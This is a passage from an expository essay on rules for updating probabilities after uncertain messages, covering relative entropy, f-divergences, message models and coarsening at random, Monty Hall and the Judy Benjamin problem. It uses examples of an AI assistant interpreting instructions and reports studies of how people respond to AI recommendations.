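where g is a convex function. MRE uses g(t) = t log t. If g(t) = −log t, the result is D(P ‖ Q), the relative entropy with the prior first. If g(t) = (t − 1)², it is the chi-squared divergence, familiar from statistical tests. All three agree with Jeffrey conditioning where it applies, but they disagree about the loaded die:

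| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRE | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Prior first, D(P ‖ Q) | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.570 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each row has an average of 5. An agent that minimised the chi-squared divergence would rule out a 1 and a 2, although the informant said nothing to exclude them.

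Dominiak and colleagues show that any two different f-divergences that are smooth enough will select different distributions under some constraint, provided there are at least four possibilities, or three with unequal priors. In their example, policymakers Alice and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three outcomes. A scientific panel reports that the true distribution is either (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) or (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). Alice uses relative entropy with the prior as the first argument and picks the second distribution. Bob uses another f-divergence, based on square roots, and picks the first, as would an agent using MRE. Alice now thinks the second outcome is more likely than Bob does, so they can find a bet that both want to take. If they had shared a model of how the panel chooses its reports and conditioned on the same report, they would still have agreed.

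All f-divergences agree that one distribution is at least as close to the prior as another exactly when some random reshuffling of outcomes turns the farther one into the nearer one and leaves the prior unchanged. But when no such reshuffling connects the distributions that a message allows, what an agent believes can depend on which distance it uses.

### The case for relative entropy

Toda argues for relative entropy by first measuring how much an agent learns about a single proposition. He requires the measure to increase smoothly with the new probability Q, be zero if Q equals the old probability P, not depend on the units, and give the same total whatever intermediate steps the agent takes. Only log(Q/P), up to a constant factor, meets all these conditions. Toda then requires the agent to minimise the average gain, weighted by its new probabilities, which is the relative entropy. His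 reason is that an agent that readily makes radical changes should not have chosen its prior. The argument gives the formula an attractive meaning, but someone who prefers another distance can reject the requirement to minimise this average.

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson placed conditions directly on the updating method, trying not to rely on any prior idea of what entropy measures. The method should give a single answer, which should be the same in any coordinate system. The answer should not depend on whether the agent handles separate pieces of information about independent systems individually or together, or on whether it updates the probabilities within a subset on their own or as part of the whole. They argued that only minimising relative entropy meets all these conditions.

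The condition about independent systems is the controversial one. Suppose an agent thinks two coins are fair and independent, and then learns that each lands heads with probability 0.7. MRE keeps the coins independent and gives two heads a probability of 0.49. Minimising the chi-squared divergence gives 0.45 for two heads, 0.25 for each mixed result and 0.05 for two tails. The agent would then expect the second coin to land heads with probability 0.64 if the first landed heads and 0.83 if it landed tails, even though it has learned nothing to suggest that one coin affects the other.

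A critic can answer that nobody said the coins would stay independent either, and that the constraint allows both possibilities. If the agent knows they are independent, it can add this to the constraint, which leaves only one distribution, so every method gives 0.49. Perhaps, then, the condition should apply only to systems the agent knows are independent. Chi-squared satisfies this weaker condition, because minimising it amounts to minimising the sum of Q²/P. For independent systems, this sum is the product of the sums for each system, so the agent can minimise them one at a time.

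Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, works out which measures survive the weaker condition, together with two others about locality and coordinates. The agent may maximise any member of the family

S(η) = [1 − sum of Q × (Q/P)^η] / (η(η + 1))

This becomes MRE as η approaches 0. It gives the chi-squared answer at η = 1, and the answer for relative entropy with the prior as the first argument as η approaches −1. All three rows of the die table therefore pass.

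This is essentially the gap in the proof. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, Uffink (1997) argues that the existing uniqueness proofs are flawed or rely on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a family of rules based on the Rényi entropies satisfies the reasonable assumptions. Rényi's measures rank distributions in the same order as Caticha's family. In *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, Jizba and Korbel (2018) also find that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow a considerably wider class of entropies than people had thought. Adding axioms does not necessarily single out relative entropy. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes that it should be impossible to infer an entropy's parameter from a uniform distribution, and finds that, of two large families, only the Rényi entropies meet this condition.

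Uffink is right that the stronger condition is an assumption, but it seems a good default for instructions. If the manager writes one line about kettles and another about toasters, the assistant should not start to think that customers' wishes about the two are connected.

Caticha accepts that the weaker condition leaves a family of measures, and uses the laws of large numbers to choose one. Suppose 100 rolls of a fair die average 5. The rolls could be two 1s, four 2s, seven 3s, fourteen 4s, twenty-five 5s and forty-eight 6s, which is close to the proportions that MRE gives. They could also be ten 3s, twenty 4s, thirty 5s and forty 6s, which matches the chi-squared answer. The first set of counts is about 470 times as probable as the second, because that many more orderings of the rolls produce it. As the number of rolls increases, frequencies near the MRE solution become far more probable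 than all others with the same average. Caticha concludes that any value of η other than the one that gives MRE conflicts with the laws of large numbers.

The argument is strong for dice and gases. Caticha admits that it is "not nearly as compelling for singular events", where a large collection of similar cases doesn't exist or seems contrived. Many instructions to an assistant concern one customer, and it isn't obvious what similar cases would correspond to the hundred rolls of a die.

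### Reformulating the problem

Trésor and colleagues try to close the gap with the single principle that an agent should give the same answer to equivalent forms of the same problem. In their example, an agent has to infer from partial information how many people are in each room of a building whose three floors have four, three and two rooms. Head counts make the example easier than probabilities would, because a higher count on one floor need not mean a lower count on another.

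If the agent learns that there are seven people on the first floor instead of five, it should not change its estimates for the other floors, as long as nothing connects the floors. If its information concerns only floor totals, it should infer the same totals as it would from a plan that showed no rooms. It should divide a floor's total among the rooms in the same proportions whatever the total is. Trésor and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions such as continuity, a method meets these requirements if and only if it minimises an f-divergence from a prior.

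They then add a requirement about ratios. Suppose the agent knows that one room on the second floor holds twice as many people as the other two together, and separately that the floor holds between 7 and 12 people. If it later learns that the floor holds 14, the ratios it inferred between the rooms should not change. This requirement narrows the options to the α-divergences, the same family that Caticha found.

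Finally, they extend the requirement from head counts to any weighted total. If people in different rooms pay different rents, information about a floor's total rent should not affect what the agent infers about how the rent is divided between its rooms. Only relative entropy with the new distribution as its first argument, the measure MRE uses, meets this requirement. Trésor and colleagues say this settles Uffink's objection, since Shore and Johnson had no axiom about reweighting.

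Trésor and colleagues' theorem fills the mathematical gap, but anyone who thought that Shore and Johnson assumed too much can object to the treatment of rent on the same grounds. A plan without rooms is plainly another description of the same building. Rent and head count, however, are different quantities, and the claim that an agent should treat information about both in the same way needs its own defence. The theorem does make it clearer which assumption the result depends on.

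Dominiak and colleagues start from an assumption that seems just as reasonable and reach a different measure. They suggest that an agent who learns only that one event is at least as likely as another should not change the total probability of everything else. Suppose the assistant gives probabilities of 0.05 to a refund, 0.45 to a replacement and 0.5 to a repair, and the manager writes that refunds are at least as likely as replacements. MRE gives 0.1875 each to a refund and a replacement and raises the probability of a repair to 0.625, although the manager didn't mention repairs. Putting the prior first in the divergence gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Dominiak and colleagues show that, among the α-divergences, only the measure with the prior first keeps the third option's probability unchanged in all such cases.

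In the example of the two coins, however, minimising D(P ‖ Q) gives two heads a probability of about 0.51, so the coins no longer look independent. MRE keeps the coins independent but changes the probability of the repairs. An agent choosing between these two measures must give up a property it would probably like to have. Reasonable people can disagree about what "closest" means, and the choice should depend on which mistake matters more. For an assistant that takes in many unrelated instructions, I would worry more about invented connections between them. But the example of the repairs shows that, under MRE, a comparison between two options can change the probability of a third.

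### Sources the assistant only partly trusts

MRE satisfies the constraint completely, which makes sense only if the assistant fully trusts it. Otherwise it can use the weighted average that Dominiak and colleagues propose:

new belief = w × prior + (1 − w) × closest distribution that satisfies the constraint

The weight w runs from 0 (full trust) to 1 (no trust). An agent that half trusts the informant about the die (w = 0.5) would assign a probability of 0.32 to rolling a 6 and expect an average of 4.25. A weight above zero also has the benefit that no possibility drops to zero probability merely because the source excluded it.

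Some evidence suggests that people update like this. In a 2026 experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, two of whom also wrote the theory, participants received recommendations from an AI system. Most did not change their beliefs when a recommendation was consistent with them. The weighted rule accounted for 91.4% of the predictable variation in their answers, compared with 42% for a modified version of Bayes' rule. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, which the weighted rule can also describe. Neither study shows that an AI system should update in the same way, and the radiologists were making a mistake.

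The main weakness of the rule is that w doesn't depend on the message. Suppose the assistant trusts the manager a good deal, with w = 0.2, and he writes that there is a live snake in a customer's kettle. If the assistant gave this a probability of one in a million before the message, it now gives it 0.8. Most people would suspect a joke or a typing error. Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed a rule in 2024 whose weight can vary with the message, but the weight still can't depend on how surprising the message is to a particular agent. For its trust to fall as claims become stranger, the assistant needs some idea of when the manager would write such things.

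### How finely to list the possibilities

In the 1980s, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld also objected that maximum entropy can give a different answer when the agent divides the same possibilities more finely.

Suppose a complaint about a kettle ends in one of three ways. An apology costs the shop nothing, a replacement costs £10 and a refund costs £20. The manager says complaints cost £15 on average. Starting from equal probabilities of 1/3, the assistant updates to 0.12 for an apology, 0.27 for a replacement and 0.62 for a refund.

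Then someone points out that replacement kettles come in red and blue. The list now has four entries, and an assistant that starts from equal probabilities gives each 1/4. With the same constraint, it arrives at 1/16 for an apology, 6/16 for a replacement in either colour and 9/16 for a refund. The probability of a replacement has risen from 0.27 to 0.375, although the assistant has learned only that the shop stocks two colours.

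| | Three possibilities, equal priors | Four possibilities, equal priors | Four possibilities, old prior kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Replacement | 0.27 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| Refund | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The last column shows the remedy. If the assistant already gives a replacement a probability of 1/3, it should split that into 1/6 for red and 1/6 for blue. MRE then gives the same answer as before, because red and blue replacements cost the same and so get the same factor. Trésor and colleagues illustrate this requirement with the plan that shows no rooms, and every f-divergence meets it.

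The objection therefore doesn't apply to MRE if the prior comes from somewhere other than the list, such as the shop's records of past complaints. It still applies to an assistant with no such records. The assistant may start from equal probabilities because it has no reason to favour any entry, but somebody chose the entries. If a designer lists "refund", "replacement" and "other", equal probabilities make all other outcomes together as likely as a refund. The same problem arises in Trésor and colleagues' framework. If they also require that renaming the possibilities never matters, the prior has to be uniform, and the result then depends on how many possibilities are named.

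## Modelling the message and conditioning on it

When a Bayesian agent receives an instruction, it estimates how likely the source was to send those words in each possible situation, rather than looking for the closest distribution that satisfies the instruction. These estimates make up a message model, which the agent uses in three steps.

1. List the messages the source could have sent.
2. For each possibility, give every message a probability, so that the probabilities of all the messages sum to 1.
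3. Condition on the message that arrived.

The last step is ordinary conditioning on a longer list, in which each entry pairs a possibility with a message. If m is the message that arrived, the new probability of a possibility x is

P(x | m) = P(x) × P(m | x) / (sum of P(y) × P(m | y) over all possibilities y)

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call the original list the naive space and the list of pairs the sophisticated space. They ask when an agent can condition on the message's content without building the longer list.

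### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall puzzle shows how this shortcut can fail. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets you switch. This time he opens door 3. Should you switch to door 2?

The content of his message is that the car isn't behind door 3. If you condition on that, doors 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2, so you have no reason to switch.

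A message model also covers what Monty would have done if the car were elsewhere. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either, and we can suppose he tosses a coin.

| Car is behind | Prior | …and he opens door 2 | …and he opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
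| Door 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The host opened door 3, so only the last column matters. Rescaling that column to sum to 1 gives door 1 a probability of 1/3 and door 2 a probability of 2/3, so switching is the better choice.

The coin toss is an assumption. Suppose instead that when the car is behind door 1, Monty opens door 3 with probability q. After he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is 0 if he avoids door 3 whenever he can, 1/3 if he tosses a coin and 1/2 if he opens door 3 whenever he can. So conditioning on the content gives the right answer only for a host who opens door 3 whenever he can. Even with that host, it gives the wrong answer when he opens door 2, because he does so only if the car is behind door 3.

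*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* makes no assumption about how Monty picks a door when he has a choice. It concludes that you have no firm reason to prefer either remaining door, since his habits may make them equally likely. But the probability that your original door wins, q/(1 + q), is never more than 1/2, so switching can't lower your chance of winning and may well raise it.

### When the content is enough

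Conditioning on a message's content is correct if the message was equally likely under every possibility it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the source replaces the exact truth with a coarser statement, and its choice of statement must not depend on which of the remaining possibilities is true. The agent then multiplies the prior of every remaining possibility by the same number, which cancels when it rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

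The condition is harder to meet than it looks. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a fair die out of your sight and can tell you only "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". If both are true, he tosses a coin to choose between them. In 6,000 rolls he will say "1 to 4" about 3,000 times: about 1,000 times each for a 1 and a 2, and about 500 times each for a 3 and a 4. So when you hear "1 to 4", the probability of a 3 is 1/6, whereas conditioning only on the message's content would give 1/4.

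He could not fix this by choosing differently between the two messages. He has to say "1 to 4" when the roll is a 1, so coarsening at random would require him always to say it for a 3 as well. But he has to say "3 to 6" when the roll is a 5, so he would also always have to say that for a 3. Grünwald and Halpern prove that whenever a source has two possible messages and sometimes sends each, the condition fails for at least one of them, unless the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

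They also prove that coarsening at random is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities are, if and only if no two possible messages overlap. Without overlap, a truthful source can send only one message in each possibility, so it sends that message with probability 1. This gives designers a reason to use forms. If a customer must truthfully tick exactly one of "refund", "replacement" and "repair", the shop's assistant can condition on the box she ticks. If she writes freely, "I don't want a repair" is true whether she wants a refund or a replacement, and customers who want one may be more likely to put it that way than customers who want the other, so conditioning only on what the sentence says could give the wrong probabilities.

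Some overlapping messages are also safe to condition on. Suppose the informant tosses a coin before looking at the die. On heads he will tell you whether the roll is odd or even, and on tails whether it is low or high. "Odd" and "low" overlap, but he says "odd" with probability 1/2 whether the roll is 1, 3 or 5, so you can condition on it. Grünwald and Halpern describe this as a random choice between sensors. Similarly, suppose the shop's manager picks a colour at random, checks the stock and reports that there are no blue kettles. He has told the assistant only about blue kettles. But if he looks over all the shelves and mentions one colour that has run out, his choice of colour may be informative.

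An agent can't tell from its messages whether coarsening at random holds. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, for any finite list of possibilities, any frequencies of messages could come from a model that satisfies the condition. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a drug trial in which some patients drop out before their final blood pressure reading. The trial's records don't show whether the drug worked as well on them as on the patients who stayed. An analyst who assumes that it did is assuming coarsening at random. In one real study, physicians judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different. An assistant that hears back from only some of its customers has the same problem, and it can learn more only by finding out what some of the silent customers wanted.

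### Messages that give probabilities

Grünwald and Halpern extend the condition to messages that give new probabilities to the cells of a partition, such as "70% chance of rain". They assume these messages are accurate, so that it rains on 70% of the days when the forecaster says this. Jeffrey conditioning is then correct if and only if the message was equally likely in all the possibilities within each cell, though it can be more likely in one cell than in another.

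In the earlier train example, the agent assigned probability 0.5 to the train being late if it rained, and the forecast raised the overall probability of a late train to 0.38. This is correct if the forecaster is as likely to say "70%" before rain that delays the train as before rain that doesn't, and likewise on dry days. Suppose instead that he is twice as likely to say it before rain that delays the train, perhaps because heavy rain is easier to predict. The forecast then raises the probability of a late train given rain from 0.5 to 2/3, and the overall probability is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.50.

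The condition is realistic for a forecaster who knows about rain and nothing else that affects trains. If all his possible forecasts concern the same partition, at least one message model always satisfies the condition. Grünwald and Halpern show that a similar guarantee almost never exists for constraints on two overlapping events, where the agent would need MRE.

### One reply, read three ways

Suppose an AI agent managing a company's server asks a user whether to keep or delete the old logs. Most users keep their logs, so the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that this user wants them deleted. The user replies "delete".

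The agent can accept the reply as certain, which makes the probability that the user wants the logs deleted 1. It can accept the reply as a constraint with a little doubt, "95% sure", which makes the probability 0.95 whatever the prior was. Or it can treat the reply as evidence from a source that is right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such users, 100 want the logs deleted, and 95 of them say so. The other 900 want to keep the logs, but 45 of them misread the question or answer carelessly and say "delete". So 140 users say "delete" and 95 of them mean it, which makes the probability 95/140, or about 0.68.

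| How the agent takes "delete" | Calculation | Probability that the user wants deletion |
|---|---|---|
| As certain | constraint Q(delete) = 1 | 1 |
| As "95% sure" | constraint Q(delete) = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| As evidence, source right 95% of the time | 95 / (95 + 45) | 0.68 |
| As evidence, source right 80% of the time | 80 / (80 + 180) | 0.31 |

The 0.95 and the 0.68 both come from a figure of 95%, but it applies to different groups of users. The constraint is right if 95% of the users who say "delete" want deletion. In the message model, 95% of the users who want deletion say "delete", and 95% of the others say "keep". The two probabilities would be equal if the prior were 0.5, which may be why the two meanings are easy to confuse. With a prior of 0.1, "delete" justifies a probability of 0.95 only if a user who wants deletion is 171 times as likely to say it as one who doesn't. If 95% of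 the users who want deletion say "delete", at most about one in 180 of the others can say it by mistake.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the evidential treatment in 1988 under the name "virtual evidence". *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) explains that it requires the probability of the evidence given the fact, whereas Jeffrey's rule requires the probability of the fact given the evidence. Its experiments show that confusing the two can lead to vastly different results. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting what an agent believes and Pearl's for improving it. In the server example, which rule applies depends on where the 95% comes from. If the company looked up past "delete" replies from similar users and found that 95% were genuine, that figure already takes the prior into account,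 and the agent should use 0.95. If the company tested how often people answer such questions correctly, the agent still has to combine the result with its prior.

In the last row of the table, the user asked for deletion, yet the agent puts the probability that they want it at only 0.31. The arithmetic is correct for a source that errs one time in five about something rare, but few people misstate their wishes that often when asked a plain question. An agent that gets this result should doubt its own figures, and it should certainly ask the user before doing anything to the logs.

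Modelling the message gives better results for strange claims than putting a fixed weight on the prior. In the earlier example, an assistant that gave its manager a weight of 0.8 became 80% sure that a customer's kettle contained a live snake. Suppose instead that the assistant keeps its prior of one in a million, and thinks the manager would report a real snake with probability 0.5 and would falsely report one, as a joke or by mistake, once in 100,000 messages. The probability of a snake is then just under 5%. The assistant trusts the manager as much as before, but a true report of something so rare is less likely than a joke or mistake.

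### When nobody knows how the source chooses

These calculations need message probabilities, which are often unknown. Van Ommen and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a quizmaster, who sees the truth and picks a true message, and a contestant, who hears the message and states probabilities. The quizmaster tries to make the contestant's predictions as bad as possible, and the contestant chooses the probabilities that do best against the quizmaster's most damaging strategy.

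If a contestant's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the best response to "1 to 4" is to give probability 1/3 each to a 1 and a 2, and 1/6 each to a 3 and a 4. In the Monty Hall puzzle, it is to give 1/3 to your door and 2/3 to the other. Both answers match those from the coin toss. Each outcome gets the same probability after every message that allows it, so a 3 has probability 1/6 whether you hear "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition reverse coarsening at random, and prove that for logarithmic penalties it identifies the quizmaster's optimal strategies.

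Van Ommen and colleagues admit that few sources try to be as unhelpful as possible, but they defend the method because it guarantees that the contestant's expected penalty can't exceed a known limit, however the source behaves. Its weakness is that the answer sometimes depends on the penalty. Squared error and the logarithmic penalty give the same answer on Monty Hall but different answers on some very similar games, so an agent might have to hold different beliefs for different purposes.

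*Updating with incomplete observations* (2014) offers a "conservative updating rule" that makes no assumption about how the source selects its messages. For Monty Hall, an agent that assumes nothing about q can conclude only that the probability of door 1 is between 0 and 1/2, which is enough to decide whether to switch. The rule would be less helpful for the logs. If the agent has no idea how often users say "delete" by mistake, its probability that this user means it could be almost anything.

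### Size and surprise

A message model can be enormous. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. This gives 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁰, without counting the possible messages. The system could store the messages it has received instead of the possibilities, but working out which possibilities agree with all the messages may be hard, and the messages may become too numerous to remember. Dominiak and colleagues also cite Liu's 2026 result that extracting the probabilities Bayes' rule needs can be computationally intractable even for an agent that understands how its source works.

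The formula uses only the probability of the message that arrived, which saves the agent a lot of work. After Monty opens door 3, you need to know how likely he was to open it in each case, and you can ignore the column for door 2. Similarly, the server agent can ignore everything the user might have typed other than "delete".

This also helps with messages that nobody foresaw. As Grünwald and Halpern note, van Fraassen's lost soldier was unlikely to have had a model of the message in mind before she radioed headquarters, and could not have known what form the model should take until she heard the answer. After hearing it, she can still ask how likely headquarters was to send that answer in each case.

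An agent that considers each message only after it arrives may not notice that its judgements conflict. Suppose the server agent sees "delete" and decides that the user is now more likely to want deletion, but would have decided the same on seeing "keep", perhaps because anyone who bothers to answer must care about disk space. If those are the only two replies and the agent is certain to get one of them, it can't be right in both cases, because if one reply raises the probability, the other must lower it. Writing down at least the main alternatives in advance exposes this kind of mistake.

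### Messages of probability zero

If an agent's model gives a message zero probability under every possibility, the formula divides zero by zero, so there is no posterior. A designer can prevent this by reserving a small probability for "any other message".

That doesn't help with exact measurements. A continuous quantity has probability zero of taking any particular value, and conditioning on such an event can give two different answers. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, use the example of two independent quantities, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These could be the errors, in grams, of two kitchen scales. The agent learns that the errors are exactly equal and must estimate how large they are.

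If it describes the news as "the difference is 0", the standard formula gives the common error x a density of exp(−x²)/√π, which is highest at x = 0. If it describes the news as "the ratio is 1", the density is |x| × exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0. The probability that the error is under half a gram is 0.52 under the first description and 0.22 under the second, although both describe the same event.

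The reason is that each description counts different near misses. Errors of 0.01 and 0.02 grams are close when compared by difference but not by ratio, since one is twice the other. Trésor and Lukashchuk resolve the ambiguity by requiring the agent to choose a measure of distance between possibilities. They then take the limit of a series of maximum entropy problems that force the agent's probability ever closer to the event. This makes the choice of distance an explicit part of the model, which data can sometimes test. The paradox rarely affects written instructions, because a message such as "the scales agree" means that they agree to the nearest gram. That event has a positive probability, and the way the scales round determines the right answer.

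### Anything goes

A more serious objection is that a message model can justify almost any belief. Dominiak and colleagues prove that for any updating rule that meets one mild requirement, some message model makes the rule look like conditioning. The requirement is that when the agent hears that an event has happened, the rule must not lower the probability of any possibility inside the event, and must lower the probability of every possibility outside it. Messages that aren't plain events, such as "A is twice as likely as B", can lead to any posterior.

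The proof uses the fact that a rule has a message model exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with a positive weight on each. The weights are the overall probabilities of the messages. The probability of a message in a given possibility is the message's weight times the posterior probability of that possibility after the message, divided by the possibility's prior probability.

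Suppose an agent whose prior probability of rain is 0.4 reacts sensibly to "it will rain" and "it will stay dry", but lowers the probability to 0.1 when a forecaster says "99% chance of rain". If the posteriors after these three messages are given weights of about 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10 respectively, they average to the prior of 0.4, and the following model makes the agent a perfect Bayesian.

| Message | Agent's new probability of rain | Probability of the message if it will rain | Probability of the message if it will stay dry |
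|---|---|---|---|
| "It will rain" | 0.9 | 0.913 | 0.068 |
| "It will stay dry" | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.782 |
| "99% chance of rain" | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.150 |

Dominiak and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule gives essentially no guidance when the agent doesn't know how its information arises, and that it is better to restrict the updating rule directly, as MRE does. They also think it unrealistic to expect a doctor to assign a probability to every report an AI system might produce.

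The result is a good reason to distrust a message model built after seeing the message, but a much weaker objection to a model based on records. The model in the table implies that the forecaster says "99%" six times as often before dry days as before wet ones, and a month of forecasts would probably refute it. MRE allows similar freedom, as the example of Peterson showed, because someone has to choose the constraint. With either method, the safeguard is to fix the interpretation before the message arrives or to check it against data.

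### How people respond to an AI system's recommendations

The experiment that favoured the weighted rule was about messages from a source that people don't understand. It is reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), where "DGP" stands for data-generating process, the way in which messages arise from the facts. The researchers recruited 377 US residents online and showed each 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. A $6 bonus rewarded honest probabilities.

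Half the participants learned nothing about the AI system. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it gave the correct recommendation for 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under. The last two rates are enough to build a simple message model. The message "More likely Over 21" is about 2.8 times (0.83/0.30) as likely if the person is over 21 as if they are under.

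Across 60,252 pairs of answers, participants left their first answer unchanged 78.6% of the time. When they changed it, the pattern was nearly the reverse of what the simple model predicts. The last column below shows the result of applying the stated rates to the average first answer in the extreme groups, and to 45% and 55% in the middle groups.

| First answer (probability of over 21) | Recommendation | Average change | Change under the simple message model |
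|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | +0.29 | +0.04 |
| 40% to 50% | Over 21 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| 50% to 60% | Under 21 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Given the same evidence, a Bayesian should change her estimate more when she is undecided than when she is nearly certain. The participants instead changed theirs most when the system contradicted something they had been nearly sure of. On average, they stopped responding to "Over 21" once their first answer was above 0.62, and to "Under 21" once it was below 0.31.

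This pattern is why the weighted rule fitted the answers better. If "More likely Over 21" means a probability of at least 0.5, someone at 0.025 should move part of the way to 0.5, and someone at 0.8 should stay at 0.8. With the weight of 0.44 on the prior that Kovach and colleagues estimated, the rule moves a person from 0.025 to 0.29, compared with an observed average of 0.32.

The simple model ignores the fact that the participant and the AI system looked at the same photograph. A Bayesian would ask how likely the recommendation was given both the face and the person's age. But if the model allows any answer to that question, it can explain any move from one probability to another, as long as neither is 0 or 1. It can't explain moves away from 0 or 1, yet participants often moved substantially away from these answers. A reported 0% might have meant "very unlikely", but Kovach and colleagues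 found that the weighted rule still fitted better when they allowed for this.

Kovach and colleagues compared two types of participant and estimated that about a third behaved more like distorted Bayesians. The other two thirds fitted a version of the weighted rule in which each person has their own idea of what "more likely" means.

By updating in this way, the participants made poor use of the recommendations. Their answers were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of the faces before the recommendation and 66.2% after it, while the AI system was right about 76.3%. Only 6.6% of participants ended up more accurate than the system, so most would have done better to adopt its recommendation every time.

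Telling people how accurate the system was didn't help either, since those who were told and those who weren't revised their answers in almost the same way. One reason may be that both groups already had a fair idea, putting its accuracy at 67% and 68% on average. People also respond to things other than accuracy. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, together with a test result that some saw as an AI prediction and others as a dipstick test. The accuracy was the same, but the physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable a system is in the particular case and how far its judgement depends on the same information as their own, and a better message model would need both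 figures too.

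## Test case: a constraint on a conditional probability

Van Fraassen's story is about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. She and her platoon are on the Blue Army's side in war games, and they get lost while scouting the opposing Red Army. Half of the area is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. They landed near the centre, so Judy gives each of the four quarters a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Red Headquarters Company area. Then the radio goes dead. What probability should she now give to being in Blue territory?

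Most people answer 1/2, as before, but MRE gives a different answer. The message seems to concern only how Red territory's probability of 1/2 is split between its two areas, with 3/8 going to the Headquarters Company area and 1/8 to the Second Company area. Grove and Halpern report that when van Fraassen put the question to seminars and conference audiences, people overwhelmingly answered 1/2.

### Why MRE favours Blue territory

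Let r be Judy's new probability of being in Red territory. The relative entropy of her new beliefs from her old ones is then

D(Q ‖ P) = r log(r / 0.5) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / 0.5) + r × d

The first two terms measure how far she shifts between Red and Blue. The last is the cost of changing the odds inside Red territory, where

d = 0.75 log(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25 / 0.5) = 0.131

The message fixes d, so she can choose only r. At r = 0.5 the first two terms are zero and the total is 0.065. If she lowers r slightly, the total falls. The first two terms barely rise, because they are at their minimum, while the last term falls because the new odds count only to the extent that she thinks she is in Red territory. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(r / (1 − r)) = −d. The odds of Red to Blue therefore fall from 1 to exp(−0.131), or 0.877, and the probability of Blue rises to 0.533.

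Since d is positive unless the announced odds are the ones she already had, Blue gains from any odds except 1:1.

| Odds inside Red territory | Probability of Blue under MRE |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.500 |
| 3:1 | 0.533 |
| 9:1 | 0.591 |
| 99:1 | 0.654 |
| Certainty | 0.667 |

Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters was causing Judy "to indulge in wishful thinking". But MRE raises her probability of being in Blue territory just as much if the odds are 1:3, when she is probably well away from the enemy's headquarters. Grove and Halpern add that she might know in advance that a message of this form was coming, with some odds other than 1:1. It would be strange if knowing this had to make her more confident of being in Blue territory before the radio had said anything.

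### What happens at certainty

The popular answer also has a difficulty, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose headquarters had said that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This seems to rule out the Red Second Company area. If she conditions on that, three equally likely quarters remain, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. Anyone who answers 1/2 for every other set of odds must then accept that the probability of Blue jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 when the stated chance of the Headquarters Company area, given Red, goes from 99.99% to 100%. Under MRE, the probability of Blue rises smoothly to 2/3, and van Fraassen took this as a decisive refutation of the popular answer.

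The reply depends on the two sentences being equivalent, and an example with a die shows that they may not be. In *Learning as Hypothesis Testing*, Vandenburgh considers an agent that learns that a die always shows 3 when it shows an odd number. MRE gives 2, 3, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each. That would be right if the agent had learned that one particular roll was not a 1 or a 5. But a die with six equally likely faces can't produce those probabilities, however the faces are numbered. If someone has repainted the 1 and the 5 as 3s, the die shows a 3 half the time, and odd numbers are as common as before.

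Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman kept the requirement that an update must agree with conditioning at certainty, and in 1986 they presented two other distances that meet it. Each gives a different answer for Judy, and they saw no principled reason to prefer one. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, show how much wider the choice is. For any f-divergence, the new probability of Red territory is

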